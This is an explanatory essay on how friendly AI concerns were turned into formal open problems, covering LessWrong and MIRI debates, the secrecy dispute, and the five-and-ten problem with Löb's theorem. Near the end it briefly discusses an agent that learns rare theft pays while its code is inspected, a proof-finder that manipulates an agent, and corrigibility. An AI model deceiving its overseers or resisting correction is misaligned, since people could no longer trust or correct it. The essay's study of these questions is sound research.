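# Turning friendly AI problems into formal open problems that a community can work on

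## What is friendly AI, and why did people want its open problems written down?

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and whose goals and behaviour remain good for them. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) explains it as "benevolent". AI research ordinarily aims to build a mind that equals or surpasses ours. Yudkowsky worried about what would happen once it succeeded, because a very capable machine might help people, harm them, or act without regard for them.

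Most researchers now say "aligned AI" rather than "friendly AI". Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a system aligned if it is smarter than humans and reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by friendly. People now also use "alignment" for the behaviour of ordinary chatbots, while "friendly AI" always referred to something beyond human ability. The older word put some readers off. A commenter on *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an Effective Altruism Forum announcement, recalled that "friendly" and "unfriendly" had seemed silly and anthropomorphic and had made the scenarios harder to believe.

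Much of the early history took place at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of his blogging. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists *Creating Friendly AI* among several founding documents on designing superhuman AI that Yudkowsky published between 1998 and 2002. These were mostly plans and designs, so an outsider with a mathematics degree could agree or disagree with them but would find little in them to solve.

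### From a worry to a formal open problem

Most people understand the question of whether an AI will keep its goals when it rewrites itself, but nobody can say what would count as an answer to the question in that form. To turn it into mathematics, someone has to define the AI, its goals, rewriting, and keeping a goal. The AI might be a program that acts only when it can prove that the action meets some standard, and its goals might be a function that gives every possible outcome a score. Rewriting might mean choosing a successor program to run in its place, and keeping a goal might mean that the successor uses the same scores and the same standard of proof. One can then ask whether such a program can ever approve a successor of its own kind. An answer would be either a design with a proof that it does so, or a proof that no permitted design can.

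The question about the proof-seeking program is a formal open problem, meaning an unsolved question stated so precisely that competent strangers would agree on whether a proposed answer is correct. That precision does not guarantee relevance. The question is relevant to the original worry only to the extent that future AI resembles a proof-seeking program, and a correct answer could fail to make anyone safer.

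Famous lists of math problems vary a lot in how well they meet this standard. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* compares the problems David Hilbert posed around 1900 with the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Experts wrote an official description of each Millennium problem, the institute has detailed rules for awarding the money, and anyone can check which problems are solved. Hilbert's list is much rougher, and some of its problems turned out to be too easy.

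LessWrong had already tried to hold itself to the strict standard. *A Request for Open Problems*, a thread about rationality in general, asked for questions with a formal, unambiguous definition, whose solution would be a formal proof. "How do I become less wrong?" did not qualify. Someone replied by asking how you should respond if offered a bet on P = NP, a famous unproved statement in computer science, and whether it makes sense to give such a statement a probability and, if so, how to compute it. This did not qualify either, because nobody had said what would make one probability better than another. Seven years later a commenter credited *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, with substantial progress on the question. Garrabrant and colleagues had to define good probabilities for unproved statements before they had anything to prove.

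### The complaint that there were no tasks

The Singularity Institute listed the "mathematical formalization" of friendly AI among the aims of its research programme, but conceded that finding the right formalisation was itself a hard research question. In December 2010, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong asked what this meant for anyone who wanted to help.

The post distinguished problems from tasks. If you want a peanut butter sandwich and have the bread, the peanut butter and the know-how, you have a task. If any of those is missing, you have a problem, and treating it as a task will slow you down. To "taskify" a goal is to break it into pieces that people can start on. The post held that this is necessary for solving anything, though not sufficient, and that the history of science makes it look easier than it is because people remember the successes and forget questions like whether there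 are infinitely many perfect numbers, which had been open since antiquity. The writer could at least imagine a route to building a general AI, through cheaper approximations to an idealised learning machine called AIXI, but saw no route to making it friendly, because it was unclear how to begin getting a machine to recognise humans as special when nobody knew what the machine would be made of. The writer thought that running a trusted person's brain as software seemed more promising, and closed by asking whether anyone had even a conjectural way to taskify friendly AI.

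Several people thought they had a research programme for friendly AI. One commenter proposed using neuroscience to discover human values and how people reason about ethics, automating that reasoning to arrive at an ideal, and giving that ideal to an AI as its goal. The commenter considered this a programme full of concrete tasks. Others asked why anyone should expect neuroscience to find a human theory of ethics in the brain, which suggests that the first step was still an open problem. Another proposal started from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. It was to work out what information defines a decision problem, then learn to extract that information from people, then look for an efficient algorithm. The original poster replied that the later steps had no detail, and that one could tell an equally long story leading from solid-state physics to friendly AI. When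 someone observed that physicists had no clear approach to the atomic bomb in 1939 and had one six years later, the poster asked whether nuclear science in 1939 had really lacked a recognisable research programme. I think this was the right question to ask about the analogy, and it did not get a good answer.

The first item on Yudkowsky's own list was a reflective decision theory, one that could reason about changing the part of itself that makes the changes. The poster thought this sounded like general AI research rather than a problem specific to friendliness, an objection that came up again in almost every later dispute.

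Will Newsome, speaking for some of the institute's visiting fellows and not for the institute itself, replied that people were already working on a roadmap. They had lists of hundreds of problems, and lists of fields that might bear on them. They preferred to work quietly for the time being, partly to avoid embarrassing the institute and partly because they did not yet know what security precautions made sense. One reader could hardly believe that anyone would hide hundreds of unsolved subproblems from a site full of willing volunteers. Newsome answered that nobody knew which of the subproblems needed solving, or whether the fellows had phrased them properly. He said they might start listing some in a few months for LessWrong or for MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians.

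So the fellows had more questions than they could use, but no way to tell which ones mattered. The original poster was still encouraged, and explained that they doubted research on friendly AI without a taskification, not research into what a taskification might look like.

### Muehlhauser's list

Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and later ran it, took up the cause. Muehlhauser's *Open Problems* (2011) complained that even people able to work on friendly AI often had no clear picture of what the open problems were. He wanted someone to do four things for each problem:

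1. define it with some precision;
2. discuss how it interacts with the others;
3. point readers to existing research;
4. suggest directions for future work.

Muehlhauser argued from precedent that defining a problem publicly brings it to the attention of clever people, and that a reward may draw them away from whatever else they were doing. Einstein's 1905 papers took up three problems he had found in a book by Henri Poincaré. Mathematicians solved about half of Hilbert's 23 problems during the twentieth century. Timothy Gowers had recently used his blog to get a mathematical problem solved collaboratively, in what became the Polymath project, and researchers in artificial life were still working from a list of 14 problems published in 2000.

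The precedents are encouraging about what a good list of problems can lead to, but less helpful for working out how to produce one. Poincaré's three problems were experimental results that existing physics could not explain, and Hilbert wrote for mathematicians who already shared most of his definitions. Friendly AI had no such experimental results and few agreed definitions.

Muehlhauser's next attempt, *So You Want to Save the World*, sorted several dozen questions into safe designs, safe goals and strategy. He warned that probably all of them were badly stated and very far from mathematical precision. "Defining each problem is part of the problem," he wrote. For example, the post mentioned the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent choosing between $5 and $10 reasons its way into taking the $5, and a commenter soon objected that the description it linked to was of a different problem.

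Muehlhauser's *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (June 2012) estimated what it would take to write the problems down properly. He wanted them written down because people who became persuaded that the subject mattered would ask what the technical research agenda was, and the institute had not explained much of it. He gave five sample problems.

- A version of Solomonoff induction in second-order logic. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and favours the shorter ones. A richer logic would let it consider worlds that no ordinary program can describe.
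- A "non-Cartesian" version of the same method, for a reasoner that is itself part of the world it predicts.
- A way to derive a utility function (a score for every outcome) from a psychologically realistic model of how people decide.
- A formal account of value extrapolation, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.
- Economic models of AI systems that improve themselves, including how fast they would do it.

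Yudkowsky knew the problems best, so he would spend a month writing them up as a series of posts. Muehlhauser would then organise a team, which he guessed would be about ten people, to rewrite the posts in academic form over several months. He budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for everyone else.

The comments showed why it mattered to rewrite the problems formally. One reader doubted that a listed problem was the right one to pose. In another comment, a reader argued that updateless decision theory, an existing proposal about how agents should choose, handled one of the listed problems well enough that it was no longer a major open problem. That claim could have been checked if the problem had been stated formally, but as written it was a matter of opinion.

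In the discussion of *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive*, Muehlhauser listed several papers in progress and said that only the one on open problems could itself count as significant research progress.

### The dispute over secrecy

Some people close to the institute thought that a list of open problems might be dangerous, and more so the better it was. In a comment on *Open Problems*, Wei Dai, the LessWrong regular who had devised updateless decision theory, asked whether Muehlhauser wanted to list the questions whose answers would let someone build a friendly AI, or only questions whose answers would be harmless if made public. The first aim seemed to Dai incompatible with the institute's traditional secrecy. He argued that the Manhattan Project would surely never have published an equivalent list for a nuclear bomb.

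Muehlhauser replied that he planned to publish problem definitions that reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and hoped not to publish any that increased it. Dai found this defensive and asked again. Muehlhauser said he had no more substantive answer yet and knew of no change in strategy. In his 2012 proposal, he wrote that much of the agenda should stay secret, for the reasons one might hide the DNA of an artificial supervirus, but that some of it was safe to share with a broad research community.

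Dai doubted that anyone could draw that line. His reasons, given in another exchange, were that it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once research has momentum. He had himself become worried that decision theory was dangerous and was having trouble giving it up. The problems also lead into one another. To work out what humanity would want on reflection, you need to know what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to the question of how to reason about mathematical facts you have not yet proved. People who start on harmless problems will drift toward dangerous ones, and as the field grows, some of them will publish whatever earns them a reputation.

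Muehlhauser said that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, and that open work had benefits as well as costs. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong regular, made the fullest case for openness. He granted that public research might raise the risk of a disaster within any given number of years. But he thought it would also lower the risk that nobody ever solves the problem, which he put at about 95% with early research and 97% without. He argued that a closed project would probably never get started unless open work first built up some theory and attracted talented people. He thought the open work should stop at some point, but not yet, because the current state of the theory was "nil".

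Dai answered that this assumed somebody would eventually try to build a friendly AI directly. If it would be better to enhance human intelligence or emulate brains first, then open research mostly helped the people trying to build AI sooner. And given the drift he had described, people would have to stop encouraging open research well before any closed project began.

Neither man had much evidence. Dai had his own experience of being unable to stop, and Nesov had two guesses that differed by two percentage points. They disagreed mainly about whether the theory of friendly AI can be separated from the theory of AI, and the answer varies from problem to problem. The same doubt came up in 2013, when a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* suggested that the paper's problem was really about planning and self-prediction. If so, work on it would help people build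 AI of any kind, and inviting the public to take part might be unwise.

By early 2013, Muehlhauser described the institute's policy on releasing research as case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to discuss whether to release one piece.

### What the institute published

The single document proposed in 2012 became a numbered series, "Open Problems in Friendly AI" (OPFAI). MIRI (2013) announced the first entry, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on 29 April. It is a 93-page report by Yudkowsky on the idea that an AI able to improve itself might do so faster and faster, and it corresponds to the last of Muehlhauser's five samples. Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up its questions, and he set up a mailing list that he meant to keep small and technical. The second entry was the tiling agents paper, which is about how an AI could trust a successor that reasons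 as it does. It is about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians.

These long documents took up a great deal of Yudkowsky's time. In an October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) later published, he said his next step was to describe a batch of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Other people then turned the Facebook discussions into posts, including Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). It presents "naturalized induction", a new name for the non-Cartesian problem of the 2012 proposal, and starts with a toy case of an algorithm predicting the next colour in a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow.

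The others in that October conversation had doubts about the whole approach. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked whether the technical problems were likely to add value and whether MIRI was engaging the right community. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Muehlhauser favored the approach partly because he thought technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and academics were more willing to listen to them.

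MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives some evidence on recruitment. It reports 227 serious applications to MIRI's research workshops between June and December 2013. MIRI had by then judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23, roughly a dozen people, were researchers with whom MIRI had had little or no previous contact. These newcomers came through workshops as well as papers, so the written problems explain only part of the recruitment.

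Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda is the closest thing to the list that people had asked for in 2010. They chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that concerned alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to future AI systems. The agenda labels fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem.

| Area | Problem | What it asks |
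|---|---|---|
| World-models | Naturalized induction | How should a reasoner learn about a world that contains it? |
| | Ontology identification | If the goal is about diamonds, how does the system find diamonds in its model of the world? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always finds the best action available to an agent? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | If an algorithm had chosen differently, what would follow for other algorithms, such as its copies? |
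| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited powers of deduction approximate consistent probabilities for logical statements? |
| | Logical priors | What probabilities should it start from? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason about agents smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can it trust agents that reason as it does, without paradox? |
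| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | How should an agent reason if it may be dangerously flawed? |
| | Utility indifference | Can an agent change goals on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the change? |
| | Domesticity | How can designers safely give an agent an incentive to have little impact? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build, from raw observations, a model in which it can locate its goals? |
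| | Ambiguity identification | How can it notice what its training data leave open? |
| | Operator modelling | How can it model people well enough to extract their preferences? |
| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

Dai had expected public research to drift toward decision theory and logical uncertainty, and these are now two of the main headings. Soares and Fallenstein concede that progress in these areas might make intelligent systems in general easier to design. But they argue that it would help much more with aligned systems, because people building a merely powerful system might get by with methods that nobody properly understands.

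This set of tasks is a large advance on 2010, but most of the entries are still not formal open problems. Utility indifference comes closest, since the question is whether something with stated properties exists, but even there someone has to define what counts as an incentive. The goal in the counterfactuals entry is a procedure that finds the best action, and defining "best" is a large part of the difficulty. On logical priors, Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody yet knows which properties to want, or which are possible. The same entry includes an example of how quickly work can progress once somebody commits to a definition. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable prior in a 2013 paper, and that July Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable method can approximate it.

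## Why is stating a problem precisely harder than it looks?

Hutter and colleagues defined the prior they wanted, which gave Sawin and Demski something to prove a theorem about. Muehlhauser thought people were worst at this step of reaching a definition. His *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, published by MIRI in November 2013, describes a path that many problems have followed. For example, philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others turned part of the argument into mathematics and proved that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. Programmers then wrote software that finds such causes in seconds.

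Muehlhauser placed each piece of the friendly AI problem somewhere on a path from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. Muehlhauser said that, for subtle reasons, it did not quite solve the problem of how to learn from experience, though some very capable thinkers had declared that it did.

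The mathematics of AIXI, the idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction, is exact, but it describes the wrong kind of agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy, like any real machine, lives inside the world she is trying to change. AIXI is in Alexei's position. It considers every world that a computer program could produce, but no program can compute AIXI, so none of those worlds contains it.

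Muehlhauser also expected that formalising these problems would take new mathematics, which was why the institute was looking for mathematicians even though, by his own account, most of its problems were still philosophy. He at first called this mathematics "fundamental". A reader objected that existing mathematics seems able to express most problems, and that people this confused about a subject have no basis for predicting what it will need. Muehlhauser dropped the word "fundamental" but kept the claim that new mathematics would be needed.

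### What earlier formalisations had to invent

Muehlhauser took heart from several people who had made a vague idea exact. Three of them show how much invention this takes.

Claude Shannon wanted to measure information. In 1948 he set aside what messages mean and treated a message as a choice from a list of possible messages, each with a probability. He wrote down three properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have, and proved that only one formula has them, apart from the choice of unit. That formula is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time carries about 0.47 bits.

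In 1965, Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a single string of digits, without using probabilities, as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones are simple by this measure, while a million random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself. The length depends on the programming language, but Kolmogorov showed that switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the string. He could not have stated this result before Alan Turing defined a universal computing machine in 1936.

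In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the strength of a preference by considering choices between lotteries as well as between goods. If you are indifferent between an orange for certain and a 70% chance of an apple, then the orange is worth 0.7 on a scale where the apple is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. They proved that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the average of some such score.

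All three used existing mathematics, which counts in favor of Muehlhauser's critic. But each had to find a new object to apply it to, and they could not have found that object by studying the words "information", "complexity" or "preference", however closely.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be exact, and similar enough to the vague concept to replace it in most uses. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems, and as simple as the other requirements allow. An explication can give up some similarity to be more fruitful, as when zoologists adopted a concept of fish that excludes whales. Shannon's measure also departs from the ordinary concept of information, since it gives pure noise the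 highest score.

Carnap also pointed out that there is no exact way to decide whether an explication is right, because the concept it replaces was never exact. So even when a formal open problem is exact, people still have to judge whether it is faithful to the informal worry behind it. That judgement is harder for friendly AI than it was for Shannon, who could compare his theory with working telephone lines.

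### The unlimited-computer test

MIRI's guidance for people who wanted to join its research included a rough test of whether a problem was ready. It asked them to imagine a computer with as much speed and memory as they liked, short of infinity. If nobody could write the program even for that computer, then people do not yet know what they are asking for, since a lack of computing power can't be the obstacle.

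Chess passes this test because, with an unlimited computer, you could follow every line of play to the end, work backwards, and choose a move that leads to the best result you can force. That program will never run, but it defines perfect play, which practical chess programs are built to approximate. MIRI's researchers thought that intelligence passed in a weak sense, because of AIXI, but that friendliness did not pass at all.

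A sympathetic reader raised a good objection to the test. Shannon at least knew the rules of chess when he worked out how a computer might play it. If researchers spent years defining friendliness for von Neumann–Morgenstern agents, and practical AI work then showed that this was a poor way to describe decision-making, they would have produced nothing, not even an answer for the unlimited computer. The reader advised letting theory and practice correct each other. MIRI replied that it had only three full-time researchers on friendly AI and could not try every approach at once. That explains the choice but does not answer the objection, since a team of any size can formalise the wrong thing.

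MIRI also applied the test to decision-making, asking in its agenda for a procedure that always finds the best available action. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody could run such a procedure, but that defining it precisely would show that we understood what a good decision is. Defining it sounds easy, since the procedure only has to go through the available actions, work out how much good each would do, and take the best.

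The difficulty is working out what each action would do. A program that runs in a fully known world will take exactly one of the actions available to it, so taking any other is logically impossible, like 7 being even. But to compare its actions, the program still has to work out what would happen if it took the others.

### Five dollars or ten

The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It reasons, "Suppose I take the $5. I always take whatever is worth more, so the $5 must be worth more, and I should take it."

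Even this story was hard to pin down. Muehlhauser had linked to a description by Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, that did not mention the two bills. A commenter rejected it and supplied the story above as the right one. People then disagreed about where the story goes wrong. One reader was reminded of the paradox of the unexpected hanging, and wondered whether an agent that escaped Löb's theorem, a result in logic, would escape the five-and-ten problem too. Someone answered that it very likely would, but that escaping Löb's theorem was the hard part. Elsewhere another reader blamed the premise "I always take whatever is worth more". This premise is a claim about the agent's behaviour, so an agent that sees itself take the $5 learns that it is false.

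The story doesn't settle which of them is right, because it doesn't specify what the agent may assume or how it gets from its assumptions to an action. To specify both, people on LessWrong used a proof-based agent, an idealised program that chooses by searching for proofs about what each action would lead to. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts there as cousin_it, described one in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The world is a larger program that calls the agent, and the agent can read the source code of both. It searches every proof up to some length for theorems of the form "if I take action A, I get utility U", then takes the action with the highest utility it has found.

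With the two bills, this agent takes the $10. The theorem "if I take the $10, the world pays 10" is easy to prove from the world's source code. To prefer the $5, the agent would need a theorem that taking the $5 pays at least 10. But if it then took the $5, the world would pay 5 and the theorem would be false, which is impossible in a sound proof system.

### How a small change makes it take the five

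Demski and Garrabrant's agent uses the proofs differently. It spends a long time looking for theorems of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y", where x and y can be $0, $5 or $10. If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Its actual payoff is the amount it takes.

We would expect such an agent to take the $10. Now let P be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", and suppose P has a proof.

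1. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In ordinary logic an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true, whatever comes after it, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So P is true.

This argument shows only that if P has a proof, then P is true. Every step rests on the source code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry out the argument too.

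That is enough because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, let □P mean the arithmetical sentence expressing that P has a proof in the theory. Löb's theorem states that if the theory proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), then it already proves P.

The theorem is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. Anyone who trusts a theory believes that whatever it proves is true. But Löb showed that the theory can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that the theory is consistent, so a theory that can prove its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

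The proof is short. Assume that the theory proves □P → P.

1. By a method due to Gödel, construct a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P". The fact that L is provable is itself provable. Putting these together, P is provable. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption it also proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
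4. But □L → P is just what L is equivalent to. So the theory proves L.
5. Since the theory proves L, it proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that P is provable in the case of the two bills. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring nothing. But the sentence about the $10 is true only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake, and thinking for longer does not help the agent.

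Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but this agent stops searching at some point, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which applies when the limit is large enough.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Patrick LaVictoire's guide to Löb's theorem, which explains why so many of the institute's papers cite it. The theorem is the basic example of what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. It also limits what an agent can prove about a successor, and it can help programs cooperate. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. The theorem's proof uses only a few rules about □, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief obey the same rules when □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". These logics normally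 assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that it does not believe contradictions. Either assumption leads to inconsistency if the agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

### Which proof comes first

In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader who had struggled with the argument traced the difficulty to the step from "P is provable" to "the agent finds a proof of P", which is a different claim. Suppose the agent acts on the first proof it finds that ranks the two bills. It might find a proof in favour of the $10 before it finds a proof of P. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that its theory never proves two conflicting things, and no consistent theory of this kind can prove that about itself. If the agent instead ignores everything except P, the argument works, but its conclusion is unsurprising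 because the agent was built so that it can never take more than $5.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent avoids the gap in the argument because it takes the $5 if it finds any proof that favours doing so, whatever else it has found. It takes the $10 only by default. They admit that they "slightly cheated" by treating the two bills differently, and go on to an agent that takes the better action according to the first proof it finds. If this agent looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the world pays the same amounts only after a long and complicated calculation, the agent may well find a spurious proof first, because a spurious proof can skip the calculation that the genuine proof has to work through.

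In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved a theorem about the hidden assumption. (UDT is Dai's updateless decision theory, which proof-based agents are meant to make exact.) He wrote out the Löbian argument line by line and marked the two lines that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it". Those lines cannot always be valid. If they were, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

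Benson-Tilsen then gave his agent a definite order of search. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payments one at a time, asks an oracle whether it is provable that the action leads to that payment, and stops at the first yes. He proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payments and on the payment it tries first for each action. In the case of the bills, if the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5. If it tries 10 first for both, it takes the $10. The world and the goal are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because of the search order, which nobody who heard the informal story would have thought to ask about.

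Vladimir Nesov suggested a way to block spurious proofs whatever the order. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the theory is sound, the agent never takes an action for this reason, because doing so would make a theorem false. So no proof that it will avoid the $10 can exist, and without one the agent cannot trivially prove that taking the $10 would bring nothing.

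Benson-Tilsen was not happy with the rule of playing chicken, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But he also showed that, in his model, the only search orders guaranteed to find the best action are those that have the same effect as playing chicken. A precise statement of the problem makes this kind of result possible, and anyone who dislikes the rule now knows that they have to change the model.

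### A test that is too easy to pass

An agent could leave the search for proofs to a separate program and only check the results. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) considers an agent that takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action is best. This agent can be led to a worse action, even though its standard seems sensible because a valid proof cannot mislead anybody about a fact. The post's malicious proof-finder ignores every proof except one for the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5", when the other action would actually yield 10. If such a proof exists, the proof-finder supplies it, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence comes true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the agent accepts it and gets 5 instead of 10. Nesov commented that such a proof-finder could get an agent to do anything.

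A proof-finder that is not designed to mislead the agent can also behave this way, if it happens to look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs. When the other action really is worth less, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right choice, so a tester who looked only at the agent's choices would not notice the error.

The discussion of the 2010 post had already turned up a similar failure with probabilities. Suppose that a module estimates how likely various statements are, and that we grade it by how little credence it gives to false ones. Action 1 would actually yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5, but the module is almost sure of two statements: "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes action 2. Both statements are now true, the first because its condition is false, so the module gets an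 excellent grade even though the agent got 995 less than it could have. Machine-written formal statements can similarly meet every formal requirement without capturing the intended problem.

The comments on cousin_it's 2012 post show why precision is useful. Another commenter asked whether one could rewrite the world so that a spurious proof still came first, while leaving the agent's proof search honest. A third, gRR, offered a series of constructions. One overlooked that the agent might find a different proof earlier, and another relied on the theory's consistency, which the agent cannot prove. After a further attempt, gRR noticed that the world would behave the same way with any agent in it, and withdrew the solution. Two strangers using pseudonyms had agreed several times on exactly where a proof failed, which nobody had been able to do in the 2010 debate about whether friendly AI could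 be broken into tasks.

### The wrong kind of "if"

All of these agents treat "if I take the $10, I get 0" as a sentence of ordinary logic, which is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. When people ask what would happen if they took it, they mean something else. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argued that substituting the logical "if" for the everyday one causes all of the trouble. In the commenter's view, people used the logical "if" because it let them reuse existing proof techniques, and although this took them impressively far, they should not be surprised to reach a limit. On this view, a formal system that avoids the five-and-ten problem is not especially hard to invent.

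There is an easy way to avoid this problem. You remove the agent from the world program, put a fixed action in its place, run the program, and repeat for each action. This always gives the right answer for the two bills. Benson-Tilsen considered a similar method but did not use it, because he wanted to understand agents that can work out for themselves where they appear in the world, for example by recognising a copy of themselves under another name. If someone outside has already marked every place where the agent's choice matters, the agent no longer has to find those places. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about describing a decision problem from outside. Once you can swap one agent for another, you have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and making that separation was most of the difficulty.

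Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't give the right meaning of "if" either. The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate what to expect given that you take it, but if you are certain not to take it, the calculation divides zero by zero. No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, and a little doubt about which action it will take makes the expectation well defined, but the expectation can still be a bad guide to what the action would do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, so it keeps turning left.

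Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes the same failure in agents that get their probabilities from logical induction. The method works like a market in which simulated traders bet on what is true. A rich enough trader can bet that some action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet is never settled, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. One remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict. This serves the same purpose as the chicken rule, and it lets the agent learn from the results.

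But the agent learns what happens when it departs from its usual policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would dismiss it as a fluke. The agent would learn that stealing benefits it. But if it made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

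### Several exact versions of one question

Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with graphs like Pearl's as ways of defining what an agent would get from an action it will not take. In the graph approach, the agent's algorithm is one of the nodes. To evaluate an action, you set that node by hand and work out what changes elsewhere. This avoids spurious proofs, because nobody has to prove anything about what the agent will do. But somebody has to draw the graph, and it has to show every place where the world depends on the algorithm, including through copies of it. With proof search, the agent can discover those places itself, at the risk of proving something useless.

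Both versions are precise, but a theorem about one need not hold for the other. Even among proof-based agents, the 2010 version takes the $10 and Demski and Garrabrant's first version takes the $5, so whether a proof-based agent solves the five-and-ten problem depends on the specific program.

According to one reply to the reader who had questioned the Löbian argument, the problem is not specific to any particular agent. The problem is what an agent that takes the $10 should believe about the reasoning of an otherwise identical agent that takes the $5. People face this question too. To imagine taking the $5, you may have to suppose that you have gone blind. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this absurd thought does you no harm, because you can still see that the $5 is worse. The two do not know how people reason this way, so they cannot yet write it as a program.

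## What do MathOverflow and the research forums each offer?

When Newsome said in 2010 that the visiting fellows might publish some of their problems, he named MathOverflow and LessWrong as places to do it. The two sites have nearly opposite standards for questions. How people manage to imagine taking the $5 is a real question, but it gives a mathematician nothing to prove. MathOverflow users would probably close it, while on LessWrong it would be an ordinary topic for a post.

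### A site for lemmas

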